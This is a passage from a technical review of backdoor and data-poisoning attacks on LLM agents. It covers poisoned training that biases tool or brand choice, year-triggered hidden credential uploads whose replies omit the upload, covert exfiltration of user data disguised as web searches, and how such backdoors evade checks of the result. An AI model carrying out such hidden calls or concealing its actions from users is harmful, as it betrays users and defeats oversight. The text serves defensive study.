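The preferences also depend on how the tools and instructions are presented. Models often favour tools near the top of the list, and DeepSeek's bias toward list position was 0.50, twice its bias toward particular tools. Rewording the instructions changed which tools GPT-3.5 chose. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the description of the most popular tool in each group, about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted on average. A tester comparing two agents therefore has to keep the tool order, instructions and tool descriptions the same.

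The baseline is hard to predict from the tools themselves. The best predictor the researchers found was how closely a tool's description matched the request, but their seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each tool.

Ordinary text can also make a model prefer a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of invented articles and guides that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool but contained no agent trajectories. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A popular tool with a lot of online documentation could probably gain an advantage the same way, without anyone intending an attack.

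A clean model is the best baseline, but its training data must be chosen carefully. The clean model in the Thought-Attack experiment learned translation from 80 examples, 40 for each of the other two tools and none for the target tool. Comparing the backdoored agent with this model therefore mixes the effect of including the target tool in the training data at all with the effect of favouring it over the others. A clean model trained on an even split of the three tools would separate these effects.

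### How many requests a tester needs

If the tester knows the proper baseline, finding a preference takes little work. Suppose a clean agent would choose each of three translators a third of the time, and the tester wants to detect an agent that chooses one of them half the time. With $p_0 = 1/3$ and $p_1 = 1/2$, the usual approximation for the number of requests is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 65.$$

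The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which can detect both unusually high and unusually low use of the tool. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. In 65 requests, the clean agent would call the tool about 22 times on average and the biased agent about 32 times.

Detecting a stronger preference takes only a handful of requests, while detecting a weak one of 40% takes about 400. If the tester has to estimate the baseline from a clean comparison model instead of assuming it, the original example takes about 136 requests for each model. All of these test sizes are practical. The requests have to be reasonably independent, since 65 rewordings of one sentence contain much less information than 65 different letters.

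A reliable baseline is hard to get. If the clean agent chooses the tool half the time, the test against one in three will still give a false alarm about 80% of the time, and more requests will make one more likely. A user who downloads a model usually can't train a clean version of it, and a different model may choose tools differently. Even a fixed reference can change without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues had to repeat their experiment on DeepSeek because the company had updated the model between runs, which made some of the first results vary strangely.

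A backdoor is easier to test when the tester knows the trigger and can remove it without changing the task. The tester can then run the same requests with and without the trigger, using the model's behavior without it as the baseline. This isn't possible when the trigger is the topic of the request, such as translation, because removing the topic changes the task.

### Three meanings of stealth

Researchers use "stealth" and similar words for different properties, and a backdoor can have one without the others.

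Syros and colleagues define stealth as normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. They measure it with the false-trigger rate and performance on ordinary tasks. A backdoor can score perfectly on both and still delete all the user's files when the trigger appears. This kind of stealth conceals a backdoor better when the trigger is rare than when it is an everyday request.

Yang and colleagues call Thought-Attack more concealed, meaning that the result is still correct when the trigger is present. The relevant measure is the pass rate on triggered tasks, or preferably the joint rate. File deletion fails this test of concealment. An agent that sent every request on every topic to the attacker would pass it if the work was good, even though it would have no stealth at all in Syros and colleagues' sense.

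Pallakonda and colleagues also measure whether the agent's reply leaves out the corrupted step. An agent that fixes a bug correctly might still give the attack away by mentioning that it uploaded the user's password. Leaving out the step is weaker evidence of stealth when the agent has only swapped one tool for another, since a clean agent may not name its translation tool either.

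## Experiments that change the tool, the vendor or the search

In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained agents to prefer a particular translation tool in one experiment, and trained shopping agents to prefer a particular brand of sneakers in the others. Only the translation experiment tests Thought-Attack itself. The shopping experiments change what the user receives, but their results are much more detailed and include a graded score for each purchase.

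### Five mixes of translation records

The translation agents started from LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The whole ToolBench dataset was too large for the researchers' computers, so they kept about 4,000 trajectories from five tool categories: films, maps, translation, transport and education. Eighty of these were about translation. Three tools could translate, and the researchers picked one of them, Translate_v3, as the target.

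They then built five versions of the training set. Each had 80 translation trajectories, but the share that used the target tool differed:

| Share using the target tool | Trajectories with the target tool | Trajectories with each of the other two tools | Target-tool trajectories as a share of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the clean model) | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 25% | 20 | 30 | about 0.5% |
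| 50% | 40 | 20 | about 1% |
| 75% | 60 | 10 | about 1.5% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | about 2% |

The researchers tested each agent on 100 translation requests and 100 requests about other things. They present the results in a chart, without giving percentages in the text. The backdoored agents were more likely than the clean one to call the target tool at least once in a task, and more likely to use it as the only tool. Their pass rates were similar to the clean agent's on both sets of requests, so users would have got their translations about as often.

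Even the strongest version of the attack needed only 80 trajectories, about 2% of the training data, but those 80 were all the translation examples the model saw. Covering every translation example probably matters more than the attack's small share of the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that such full coverage is realistic, since an attacker who wants one tool used for every translation can make sure that every translation example uses it.

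### What the choice of records implies

The researchers made these versions by selecting real trajectories and wrote no false ones. The 100% version uses 80 trajectories with the target tool, and the clean version uses 40 with each of the others, so the researchers must have had at least 160 real translation trajectories, unless they reused some. An attacker who maintains a public dataset could therefore create the bias just by deleting records. Comparing the dataset with an older copy would show which records were missing.

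A developer could produce the same bias by accident, for example by collecting translation records during a week when two of the three services were down.

Yang and colleagues suggest a good use for this kind of training, which is to build personalised agents that reason and act the way their user wants. A company with a contract for one translation service might want the agent that the 100% version produces. The training is an attack when someone else chooses the tool without the user's knowledge.

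In the 25% version, the target tool has 20 of the 80 trajectories and its two competitors have 30 each, whereas an even split would give each tool about 27. A model that copied these proportions would therefore choose the target less often than an agent with no preference. If the 25% agent calls the target more often than the clean agent does, this shows that it has learned to use the tool, not that it favours the tool over the competitors.

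The clean model is a poor baseline for the opposite reason, since it had no examples of the target tool. If it calls only the other two tools, its attack success rate is zero. An agent that chose evenly among all three would have a rate of about 33%, despite having no preference for the target.

The 25% agent is probably a better baseline for the stronger attacks, because it has seen all three tools. Comparing it with agents trained on 50%, 75% and 100% shares would show how the preference grows with the share, and whether the agent copies the training mix or exaggerates it. If an agent trained on a 50% share used the tool for 80% of requests, for example, an attacker could get a strong effect from a dataset that looks fairly balanced.

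When the researchers changed the mix of tools, they may also have changed the mix of requests. The trajectories came from the part of ToolBench in which each request involves functions of a single tool, so a request that goes with the target tool may ask for something that tool does particularly well, such as detecting the language before translating. A cleaner experiment would take the same 80 requests and record a solution to each one separately with each of the three tools.

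Part of the effect could also come from outside the agent. Yang and colleagues trained a separate retrieval model, which searches a large catalogue for tools that suit a request. If such a model returns only one translator, the agent has no choice of translator. The reported success rates don't separate the agent's preference from the effect of which tools were retrieved.

These problems don't undermine the basic finding that the training examples can shift an agent's choice of tool without an obvious drop in its pass rate.

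### Training an agent to favour one brand

The shopping agents worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches, clicks through products and buys one. The agents started as the chat version of LLaMA2-7B and were trained on the 1,866 trajectories that Zeng and colleagues had published. Of these, 351 were about shopping and the rest were about five other tasks, such as querying a database.

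To make the poisoned examples, the researchers had GPT-4 shop for sneakers with an added instruction to favour Adidas. They checked by hand that each trajectory showed the intended behaviour and kept only those with a reward above 0.6 out of 1. This gave them 50 examples for each of two attacks, one triggered by the word "sneakers" in the request and the other by Adidas shoes in the search results.

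The quality filter is looser than the one Zeng and colleagues used, which required a perfect reward for shopping tasks. A developer who applied that stricter rule to donated data would have removed every poisoned example that scored between 0.6 and 1. The attacker would then have needed examples in which an Adidas shoe met every requirement, which exist but are harder to collect.

There were two clean comparison models. One learned from the original data only. The other also had 50 new, unpoisoned trajectories for the same sneaker requests, to separate the effect of the poison from the effect of extra practice. Each agent then received 100 sneaker requests. The two attacks used slightly different requests, which is why the clean models have two sets of scores:

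| Training data | Trigger in request: attack success | Pass rate | Reward | Trigger in search results: attack success | Pass rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0% | 86% | 65.36 | 9% | 86% | 64.47 |
| With 50 unpoisoned examples | 0% | 84% | 61.78 | 7% | 86% | 54.76 |
| With 5 poisoned examples | 37% | 81% | 49.72 | 17% | 82% | 45.20 |
| With 10 | 51% | 91% | 64.15 | 48% | 94% | 49.76 |
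| With 20 | 73% | 89% | 56.85 | 49% | 92% | 48.40 |
| With 30 | 83% | 79% | 46.63 | 50% | 91% | 44.88 |
| With 40 | 100% | 90% | 56.46 | 78% | 89% | 38.55 |
| With 50 | 100% | 94% | 48.33 | 78% | 89% | 39.98 |

When the trigger was in the request, 40 poisoned examples were enough for the agent to favour the brand in all 100 tests. Fifty poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the shopping trajectories and 2.6% of the whole training set.

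The agent reacted less reliably when the trigger was in the search results. Its success rate stayed at about 50% with 10, 20 or 30 poisoned examples, then rose to 78%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model finds it harder to notice and react to a trigger in an observation than in a request. This seems plausible, since the agent has to pick out one brand name from a page listing many products. It also has to make a judgement that depends on the page, while the agent triggered by the request can add the same word to every sneaker search.

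For the attack through search results, the researchers chose requests on which a clean model wouldn't buy Adidas. Clean models still bought Adidas in 7 to 9% of the tests, perhaps because their choices vary between runs. The 50 poisoned examples therefore raised the rate by about 70 percentage points.

### How a poor purchase can still pass

With 50 poisoned examples, both agents had higher pass rates but much lower rewards than the clean models. Someone who looked only at pass rates might think the poison had improved the agents.

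The average reward and the pass rate can differ this much because the reward includes partial credit. WebShop grades a purchase by how well the product matches the requested type, features, options and price limit, so sneakers that meet three of a user's five requirements earn part of the reward. The pass rate counts each purchase as either a pass or a failure, and partial matches must often have counted as passes here. If only perfect purchases had passed, an agent with a 94% pass rate would have an average reward of at least 94.

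A rough calculation shows how much the purchases themselves got worse. Assume that a task the agent failed to complete earned no reward. The average reward for a completed task is then the overall reward divided by the pass rate:

$$\frac{48.33}{0.94} \approx 51 \quad \text{(poisoned)}, \qquad \frac{61.78}{0.84} \approx 74 \quad \text{(clean, with the extra examples)}.$$

The gap is about 13 points for all tasks but about 22 points for completed ones. For the trigger in the search results, the same calculation gives about 45 for the poisoned agent and 64 for the clean one. Even the average reward understates the loss, because the poisoned agents finished more tasks but bought worse products.

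Yang and colleagues suggest two causes for the loss, unfinished tasks and poorer matches. In the run with 50 examples, the poisoned agent left fewer tasks unfinished than the clean agents, so poorer matches must explain most of the loss. In the run with 30 examples, the pass rate was only 79%, so unfinished tasks may have mattered more.

In one published test case, the user asked for men's fashion sneakers with lace closure and a rubber sole, in size 8 and for less than $180. The clean agent bought a Levi's pair listed at $32.95 to $38.95, while the poisoned agent searched for Adidas and bought a pair for $74.95. The price affects the reward only if it exceeds the limit, which neither pair did, so the user could have paid roughly twice as much without any effect on the score.

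The clean agent's search results in that example also included an Adidas pair for $129.99. An agent with the trigger in its search results might have bought that pair instead, for more than three times the price of the Levi's. Neither agent opened the full product description before buying.

The attack is easy to see in the poisoned agent's log. The agent's first thought is to look for men's Adidas sneakers, although the user never mentioned the brand, so anyone who compared the request with the first search would see the added word. If the trigger were in the search results instead, the search would look normal, and a reader would have to judge whether the agent had a good reason to pick the shoe it picked.

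### How certain the loss is

The reward doesn't fall steadily as the attack gets stronger. When the request contained the trigger, the agent trained on 5 poisoned examples favoured Adidas in 37% of tests and had a reward of 49.72. The agent trained on 40 favoured it in every test and had a higher reward, 56.46. If the brand preference were the only cause of the drop in reward, the second agent should have scored lower than the first.

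Chance probably explains some of this. If scores for individual purchases typically differ from the average by 35 points, two equally good agents tested on 100 separate requests each could differ by about 10 points by chance. Training adds more variation because the same data can produce slightly different agents, and the paper reports only one score for each version. Scores varied among the clean models too. In the second test, adding 50 harmless examples lowered the reward from 64.47 to 54.76.

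The evidence that poisoning lowers an agent's reward is stronger when the trigger is in the search results than when it is in the request. In the search-result case, all six poisoned agents had a lower reward than both clean models, and the two most reliable attacks had the lowest rewards. When the trigger was in the request, one of the six poisoned agents scored above the better-matched clean model.

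Another experiment produced the opposite pattern. The researchers mixed about 3,800 ordinary chat conversations into the training data, as a developer might to keep the agent good at general tasks. They kept 50 poisoned examples, which now made up only 0.9% of the data. The clean model completed 92% of the sneaker requests, while the two poisoned agents completed 83% and 80%. But the rewards were almost the same, at 47.38 for the clean model and 48.55 and 46.55 for the poisoned ones.

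In this setting, the pass rate would have been a better warning sign than the reward. The poisoned agents also did worse on shopping requests unrelated to sneakers, where the average reward fell from about 53 to 44. A developer with a clean model for comparison could have noticed this drop. But the clean model had no extra sneaker examples this time, so the comparison is less well controlled than the main one.

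Yang and colleagues conclude from this experiment that larger and more varied training data barely reduces the attack's effectiveness. That holds when the trigger is in the request, where attack success fell from 100% to 99%. When the trigger is in the search results, however, attack success fell noticeably, from 78% to 64%. The graded score sometimes shows a loss that the pass rate misses, so a tester should look at both.

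### How far the preference spreads

A preference for Adidas sneakers could spread to other products or disturb the agent's other work. The researchers tested for this with 200 shopping requests that didn't mention sneakers, using the agents whose trigger is in the user's request. The clean models never bought Adidas, while the poisoned ones did so once or twice.

All of these purchases were for requests about shoes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model represents "shoes" and "sneakers" in a similar way, so "shoes" sometimes activates the backdoor too. The average of 1% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone shopping for boots or sandals. If 10 of the 200 requests were about shoes and 2 of them led to Adidas, the rate for shoe requests would be 20%. An attacker might accept the extra Adidas sales because they fit the goal, but each one gives a tester another chance to notice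 the pattern.

The researchers also trained agents with a wider trigger that covered shirts, boots, clothing and other goods the brand sells. Attack success was 68% with the trigger in the request and 61% with the trigger in the search results. The agents completed 80% of the tasks, compared with 81 to 91% for the clean models, and the reward fell by only about 4 to 6 points. The paper gives the same pass rate (80%) and reward (36.99) for both attacks. This could be a coincidence, but the two agents were trained separately, so a copying error seems more likely and at least one pair of numbers is doubtful.

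A wider trigger earns the attacker more because it affects more purchases, but it works less reliably because more clean training examples contradict the poisoned ones. It also gives the user more chances to notice that the same brand keeps appearing. Translation is a convenient topic for an attacker because users request it often, yet it is a small category in the training data.

The poisoned agents' performance on the other five tasks changed less consistently. With the trigger in the request and 50 poisoned examples, success on database tasks was 23.67%, compared with 28% for both clean models. With the trigger in the search results, it was 26%, close to the clean models' 26.67 to 28%. Yang and colleagues think the first attack does more damage because it changes the agent's first thought, and this change carries over into unrelated tasks. The second attack leaves the first thought normal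 because the trigger appears only later, in the search results.

The explanation makes sense, but the differences are small. Fifty harmless examples also lowered success on simulated household tasks from 86% to 80% in one of the clean models, so a drop of a few points doesn't have to come from the poison.

### An old and weak agent

These 2024 results come from a 2023 model that was a poor agent even without the attack. The clean version completed only 11% of the operating-system tasks and chose the right step in a web-navigation test less than 5% of the time. Current agents are far more capable, so the exact rates shouldn't be carried over to them.

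The results could change in either direction. A better model might learn the preference from fewer examples, because it picks up patterns in training data more easily. It might also be better at finding the most suitable Adidas shoe, which would reduce the loss in reward and make the attack harder to notice. But a model that has learned to compare products carefully might resist buying a clearly worse one. Retraining a current model on the same mixes of records would help settle this.

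Yang and colleagues tested each attack on only one task, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Translation and sneakers are also rather easy cases for the attacker, because several translators can do the same work and a large brand makes shoes that suit many requests. An agent that had to favour one airline would more often face a request that the airline couldn't meet, and would then have to fail the task or give up the preference.

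### Later attacks on an agent's choices

Most other work on steering agents doesn't try to preserve the user's result. *BadAgent* (Wang and colleagues, also 2024) includes a shopping agent that buys a product of the attacker's choice once it meets the trigger. This completes the user's task only if the user happened to want that product. The attack is therefore easier to notice than one that favors some suitable sneakers over others, but by the time the user sees the purchase, it may be too late to undo it.

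The backdoors still worked after the researchers fine-tuned the agents again on trustworthy data, so a company that downloads a poisoned agent and adapts it to its own work may keep the backdoor without knowing it.

This seems to differ from the result for the wider shopping trigger, where clean examples apparently weakened the attack. The contents of the clean data may explain the difference. Clean data will almost never include a secret trigger phrase, so further training gives the model no reason to change its response to that phrase. But it could easily include translations done with other tools, so further training might weaken a tool preference more when the trigger is an ordinary translation request. Fine-tuning the translation agents again on an even mix of tools could test this.

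*Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) extends the attacker's control over several steps. Its backdoor depends on a series of triggers in a fixed order. The first trigger starts the sequence and the environment supplies the rest, so the agent can respond to what it finds on the way. The attack almost always succeeded and rarely fired by mistake. However, the active backdoor leads the agent away from the user's task, so the task isn't completed and a check of the result could catch the attack.

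On normal tasks, the backdoored agents in that study performed better than before and coped better with distractions in their environment. The training examples included unpredictable situations, which apparently taught the agents to handle them. An attacker could use this to make a poisoned model more attractive than a clean one. Testers therefore can't rely on a general loss of ability to reveal a backdoor, even though backdoors seemed to cause such a loss in some of the shopping agents.

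*AutoBackdoor* (2025) plants biased recommendations in chatbots, including newer ones such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. A language-model agent produces the triggers and poisoned examples automatically, and the paper reports attack success above 90% with a small number of examples. This suggests that brand preferences are not limited to Llama 2, and that an attacker no longer has to write or check each example by hand, as the researchers did for the sneakers.

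The user of such a chatbot still gets an answer, and the recommended product may be adequate. But the user can see the brand name in the reply and decide whether to follow the advice, whereas a shopping agent with the same bias makes the purchase itself.

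## Experiments that add a hidden tool call to correct work

An agent can do the user's task correctly and add one tool call that the task doesn't need. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this in the most detail. Their agents do the software work a user asks for and, in the same step, try to upload the credentials stored on the user's machine. The upload address didn't exist and the researchers attacked no real system, so their results measure how often the models wrote the malicious call, not how often a theft would succeed.

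### Two copies of every conversation

The researchers had large language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running operating system commands. They used 3,181 for training and kept the other 6,274 for testing.

A program then made two copies of each conversation. In the clean copy, the system message gives a date in an earlier year and the tool calls are unchanged. In the poisoned copy, the system message gives the trigger year, and the program adds one fixed upload command beside the assistant's first tool call, followed by a fake confirmation that the upload worked. Everything else is the same, so a model can learn when to upload only from the year.

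A short program can produce poisoned records of this kind, whereas the sneaker trajectories needed GPT-4 to complete shopping tasks in the attacker's way.

The researchers fine-tuned two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on both the clean and the poisoned copies. They trained the comparison models only on the clean copies. The poisoned models were therefore trained on twice as many examples. Because each poisoned copy also contains the correct tool call, this extra practice could hide a small loss of ability caused by the poison.

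### Results with and without the trigger year

Each model faced 1,000 conversations with the trigger year and 1,000 without it, at the lowest temperature:

| Model | Correct call without the trigger | Attack success | False triggers | Reveal | Bundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 4B, clean comparison | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.2% |
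| 8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 8B, clean comparison | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 97.0% |

The backdoor fired almost every time the trigger year appeared and almost never otherwise. A poisoned model also scored about 30 points higher than the original on this kind of work, so a user who compared the two might choose the poisoned one.

The researchers trained four more versions with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the upload when the trigger was present and penalised it otherwise. These versions had attack success rates of 99.7 to 99.9%, so the extra stage barely improved the attack.

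The smaller model made both the malicious call and the legitimate one in about 96% of triggered conversations, and the larger model did so in about 97%. But the same models made the correct call in only 88 to 89% of untriggered conversations, and the gap is too large to be chance. The trigger is unlikely to make an agent better at its work, so the two measures probably use different tests. For example, one might require the right command and the other only the right tool. The joint rate could therefore overstate how often the legitimate call was correct.

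Attack success also stayed at 96% or higher when sampling was made more random, up to a temperature of 1.2. At 2.0, it fell to 58% in one version of the smaller model, and Bundling in the larger imitation-trained model fell from 97% to 87%.

### Why the reply leaves out the upload

None of the poisoned models' responses mentioned the upload at the lowest temperature, and fewer than 0.4% did at higher temperatures.

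The poisoned model does not mention the uploads because of how its training data was made. The program inserted each upload into a finished conversation and left the assistant's reply unchanged, so the model was trained on thousands of ordinary replies that came directly after a record of an upload.

The later reinforcement learning rewarded uploads twice as much when the reply didn't mention them, but by then there was no room for improvement.

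In the control test, the original model mentioned the same upload in over 90% of its responses, so fine-tuning caused the silence.

The control doesn't show which half of the training data caused the model to leave the upload out of its summary. The clean copies could be responsible, because they also teach a particular style of summary and the original model wasn't trained on them. Showing the upload to the clean comparison models would have tested this. If those models also failed to mention it, then ordinary fine-tuning on tidy summaries can make an agent's account of its actions less complete, even when nobody intends an attack.

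### How many poisoned examples the backdoor needs

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4B model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and success became common at about 1,000. The researchers conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean data won't protect a developer if the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

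Their evidence that success doesn't depend on the share of poisoned examples is weaker than they suggest. They see no steady trend when they group the runs by share, but the backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with the lowest shares and in all 4 runs with the highest. The success rate dipped once in between, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, which could easily be chance. The better evidence for their conclusion is that small numbers of poisoned examples failed to install the backdoor even when they made up almost half the data.

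The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, so the experiment can't show that 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among a million clean ones. The researchers point to similar findings from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents at that stage were enough to install a simpler backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

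The threshold of 750 shouldn't be treated as a general rule either. Yang and colleagues needed only 40 poisoned examples to make their shopping agent favour Adidas in every test. The studies used different models and behaviours, and the word "sneakers" may be easier to learn as a trigger than a specific year in a system message.

Even a large number of poisoned examples didn't guarantee that the attack would work. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer couldn't have told from the loss which models had the backdoor.

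This unpredictability is a bigger problem for an attacker who only contributes data to another developer's training run, because they get one attempt and can't check the result beforehand. An attacker who publishes models can train several, test them and release the one that works.

### When the backdoor fires without its trigger

With too little clean data, the models learned to make the upload but not when to leave it out. The table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor was installed, and counts it as conditional if it fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests:

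| Clean examples | Backdoors installed | Still conditional | Median false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Pallakonda and colleagues explain this by comparing the amounts of poisoned and clean data. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoors stayed conditional, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. This makes sense because a model that sees the upload in most of its training conversations may learn it as a normal part of the job.

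The number of clean examples alone fits the same runs slightly better than the balance of poisoned and clean examples does. With at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 of 35 backdoors stayed conditional, compared with 4 of 28 when there were fewer. That cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so a new experiment would be needed to confirm it. An attacker could have enough data for a hidden backdoor with 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples if only the balance matters, but not if the model needs a minimum amount of clean data.

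### One payload, one trigger, one model family

All these results come from two small models in one family, and the data-quantity study used only the smaller one. Every poisoned example contained the same upload command. A model that had to write a different command for each machine might need more examples or make more mistakes.

Pallakonda and colleagues describe an agent that turns malicious once the date reaches a chosen year, but every poisoned example used exactly that year as the trigger, so the model might stop uploading the following January. They expect that a region, an account or a topic could replace the year, but they didn't test this.

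The test conversations came from the same process as the training conversations. A real user might describe tasks differently, or run the model in software that states the date in another format or omits it. The 99.6% figure is good evidence that the models learned the behaviour, but the rate could be much lower in everyday use.

### How an added call differs from a changed choice of tool

A clean agent has no reason to upload a user's credentials, and the clean comparison models never did so in the tests. Researchers can therefore interpret the attack success rate without a baseline, which they would need for a backdoor that makes the agent prefer a particular tool.

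The added call also doesn't have to help with the user's task, so the attacker can attach it to any kind of request without lowering the quality of the work.

However, unlike calling a translator in a translation task, uploading credentials has no obvious legitimate purpose. An attacker can partly get around this by making the added call resemble one the agent would normally make.

### A leak that looks like a search

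Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to add a hidden tool call to correct work. The models acted as assistants for livestreaming, dementia care and AI courses. The backdoor fires when a question contains a chosen combination of one to five ordinary terms from the field, so users can trigger it without knowing.

The backdoored agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as their name, email address and location. It then runs a normal web search and, in the same step, sends a second request to the attacker's server with the user's details encoded in the web address. In the published example, an agent without the backdoor makes only the normal search.

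The agents carried out this sequence for 94.3 to 98.8% of triggered questions. Longer triggers worked slightly better than single words. The false-trigger rate was 0.8 to 1.2% for single words and at most 0.3% for longer combinations.

The false-trigger rates come from 5,000 general questions, few of which will be about livestreaming or dementia. False triggers may therefore be more common for people who mostly ask a specialised assistant about its own field.

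The added request can also affect the rest of the conversation, unlike the upload in *SilentCall*. The attacker's server sends back a relevant passage, which joins the agent's other search results. For example, if the passage mentions that internet speeds vary by region, the agent may ask the user where they live and then leak the answer on the next turn.

Zhang and Pei estimate that an agent could leak about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns if the user always cooperates, and about 2.6 if each turn has a 50% chance of keeping the conversation going and the trigger active. They calculated these figures from separate success rates rather than measuring them in conversations with real users. Their formula gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for the fully cooperative user, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but their claim that longer conversations can leak more is still plausible.

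### Coding agents in unfamiliar repositories

Syros and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still works in settings unlike its training data. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on coding tasks, and put the trigger in the results of the agent's tool calls, such as a file's name or contents. They tested the models on held-out tasks from the training collection and on ordinary requests in five real open-source repositories.

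The table gives attack success for the two added actions that let the user's task continue. "Lower" and "higher" refer to the amount of poisoned data, equal to 25% and 50% of the clean data:

| Added action | Model | Familiar tasks, lower | New repositories, lower | Familiar tasks, higher | New repositories, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the user's later commands to the attacker | 4B | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
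| Send the user's later commands to the attacker | 9B | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Open a remote connection | 4B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| Open a remote connection | 9B | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

With less poisoned data, the backdoor worked well on familiar tasks but often failed in new repositories. *SilentCall* includes only tests on familiar tasks, so its near-perfect success rate may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

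Doubling the poisoned data fixed most of this problem. Syros and colleagues credit the higher poison rate, but the number of poisoned examples also doubled. If the number matters rather than the rate, as Pallakonda and colleagues argue, a dataset twice the size with the same number of poisoned examples might work as well.

After a short stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, the 4B model's attack success rate in new repositories rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. With about 100 trials, the rise could be due to chance, but the extra training didn't remove the backdoor.

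The models learned to write notes in their reasoning about the trigger and the malicious call, and the attack depended on these notes. When the researchers removed the notes from the training data, attack success in new repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. The larger model still attacked in 61% of familiar tasks, so it had learned part of the behaviour without the notes.

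The backdoor's success also depended on the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The researchers built the poisoned examples in Claude Code, where the backdoor worked in 97% of trials for the smaller model and 91% for the larger one. In Codex, which uses a different format for commands, the rates fell to 37% and 63%.

An attacker can also create this dependence deliberately. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if Claude Code offered the model a particular tool. When the tool was available, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on one model and 95% on the other. It never succeeded when the researchers removed the tool or replaced Claude Code with another program.

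### What happened to the user's task

Syros and colleagues measured ordinary performance on two coding benchmarks that contained no triggers. The first stage of training lowered both models' scores, and the reinforcement learning was meant to reverse the drop. It mostly did so for the 4B model, which ended at 35.6% on one benchmark, up from the original model's 31.0%, and 40.9% on the other, down from 42.9%.

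The 9B model didn't recover as well. It ended at 36.5% and 47.3%, down from 40.9% and 54.3%. Much of the remaining loss came from runs that hit the time limit. Without those runs, it scored higher than the original on the first benchmark and about a point lower on the second.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the poison, because the original models had none of the extra training. A loss could come from fine-tuning on another model's records, which can weaken small coding models even when the data is clean, and a gain could come from the additional practice on coding tasks. Comparison models that went through both training stages with clean data would have made the cause easier to identify.

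All three studies give better evidence about the attack than about the user's task:

| Study | User's task without the trigger | User's task with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Correct tool call in 88 to 90% of conversations | Legitimate call present in 95 to 97% of attacks |
| Zhang and Pei | Score on a general chat test down by less than 1% | No score in the main results |
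| Syros and colleagues | Coding benchmark scores fully or partly recovered | No score for the tasks in the new repositories |

Only Pallakonda and colleagues measured the user's work and the attack together, and they checked a tool call rather than a finished task. Most of the triggered tasks probably still succeeded, since an extra upload doesn't change the code. But the extra call adds text to the agent's context and takes time, and the coding agents were already running out of time more often. Measuring how often an agent both completes the task correctly and carries out the attack would settle this.

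## Why checks of the result miss these backdoors

An outcome check can miss a backdoor in two ways. The test may never contain the trigger, so the agent behaves normally. Or the test may trigger the backdoor, but the result is still correct and the tester checks nothing else. A tester can address the first problem by varying the requests, dates and tools in the hope of hitting an unknown trigger, but this doesn't help with the second problem.

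### Missing triggers and correct results

Three backdoors show the difference:

| Backdoor | Would an ordinary test contain the trigger? | Is the result correct when the backdoor fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the user's files on reading a secret word | No | No |
| Uploads credentials in a chosen year, alongside correct work | Only if the test uses that year | Yes |
| Sends every translation through the attacker's tool | Yes, if it includes translations | Yes |

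The file-deleting backdoor goes unnoticed only because nobody types the secret word. One test that included the word would expose it, even if the tester checked only the final state of the files.

Ordinary requests set off the translation backdoor, so tests that use such requests set it off too. The agent still passes because the tests check only the result, and the French is good.

### How much one result can reveal

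A standard inequality puts a limit on any outcome check. Let $x$ be everything the tester sees for one task, meaning the request and the final result. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of seeing $x$ with a clean agent and $Q(x)$ the probability with a poisoned one. The total variation distance between them is

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the two agents produce every result equally often and 1 if they never produce the same result. (The measure of tool bias in *BiasBusters* is the same distance, taken between a model's choices and an even split.)

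A test is a rule that gives each $x$ a probability $\phi(x)$ of raising the alarm. It detects the poisoned agent with probability $\sum\phi(x)Q(x)$ and falsely accuses the clean one with probability $\sum\phi(x)P(x)$. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then

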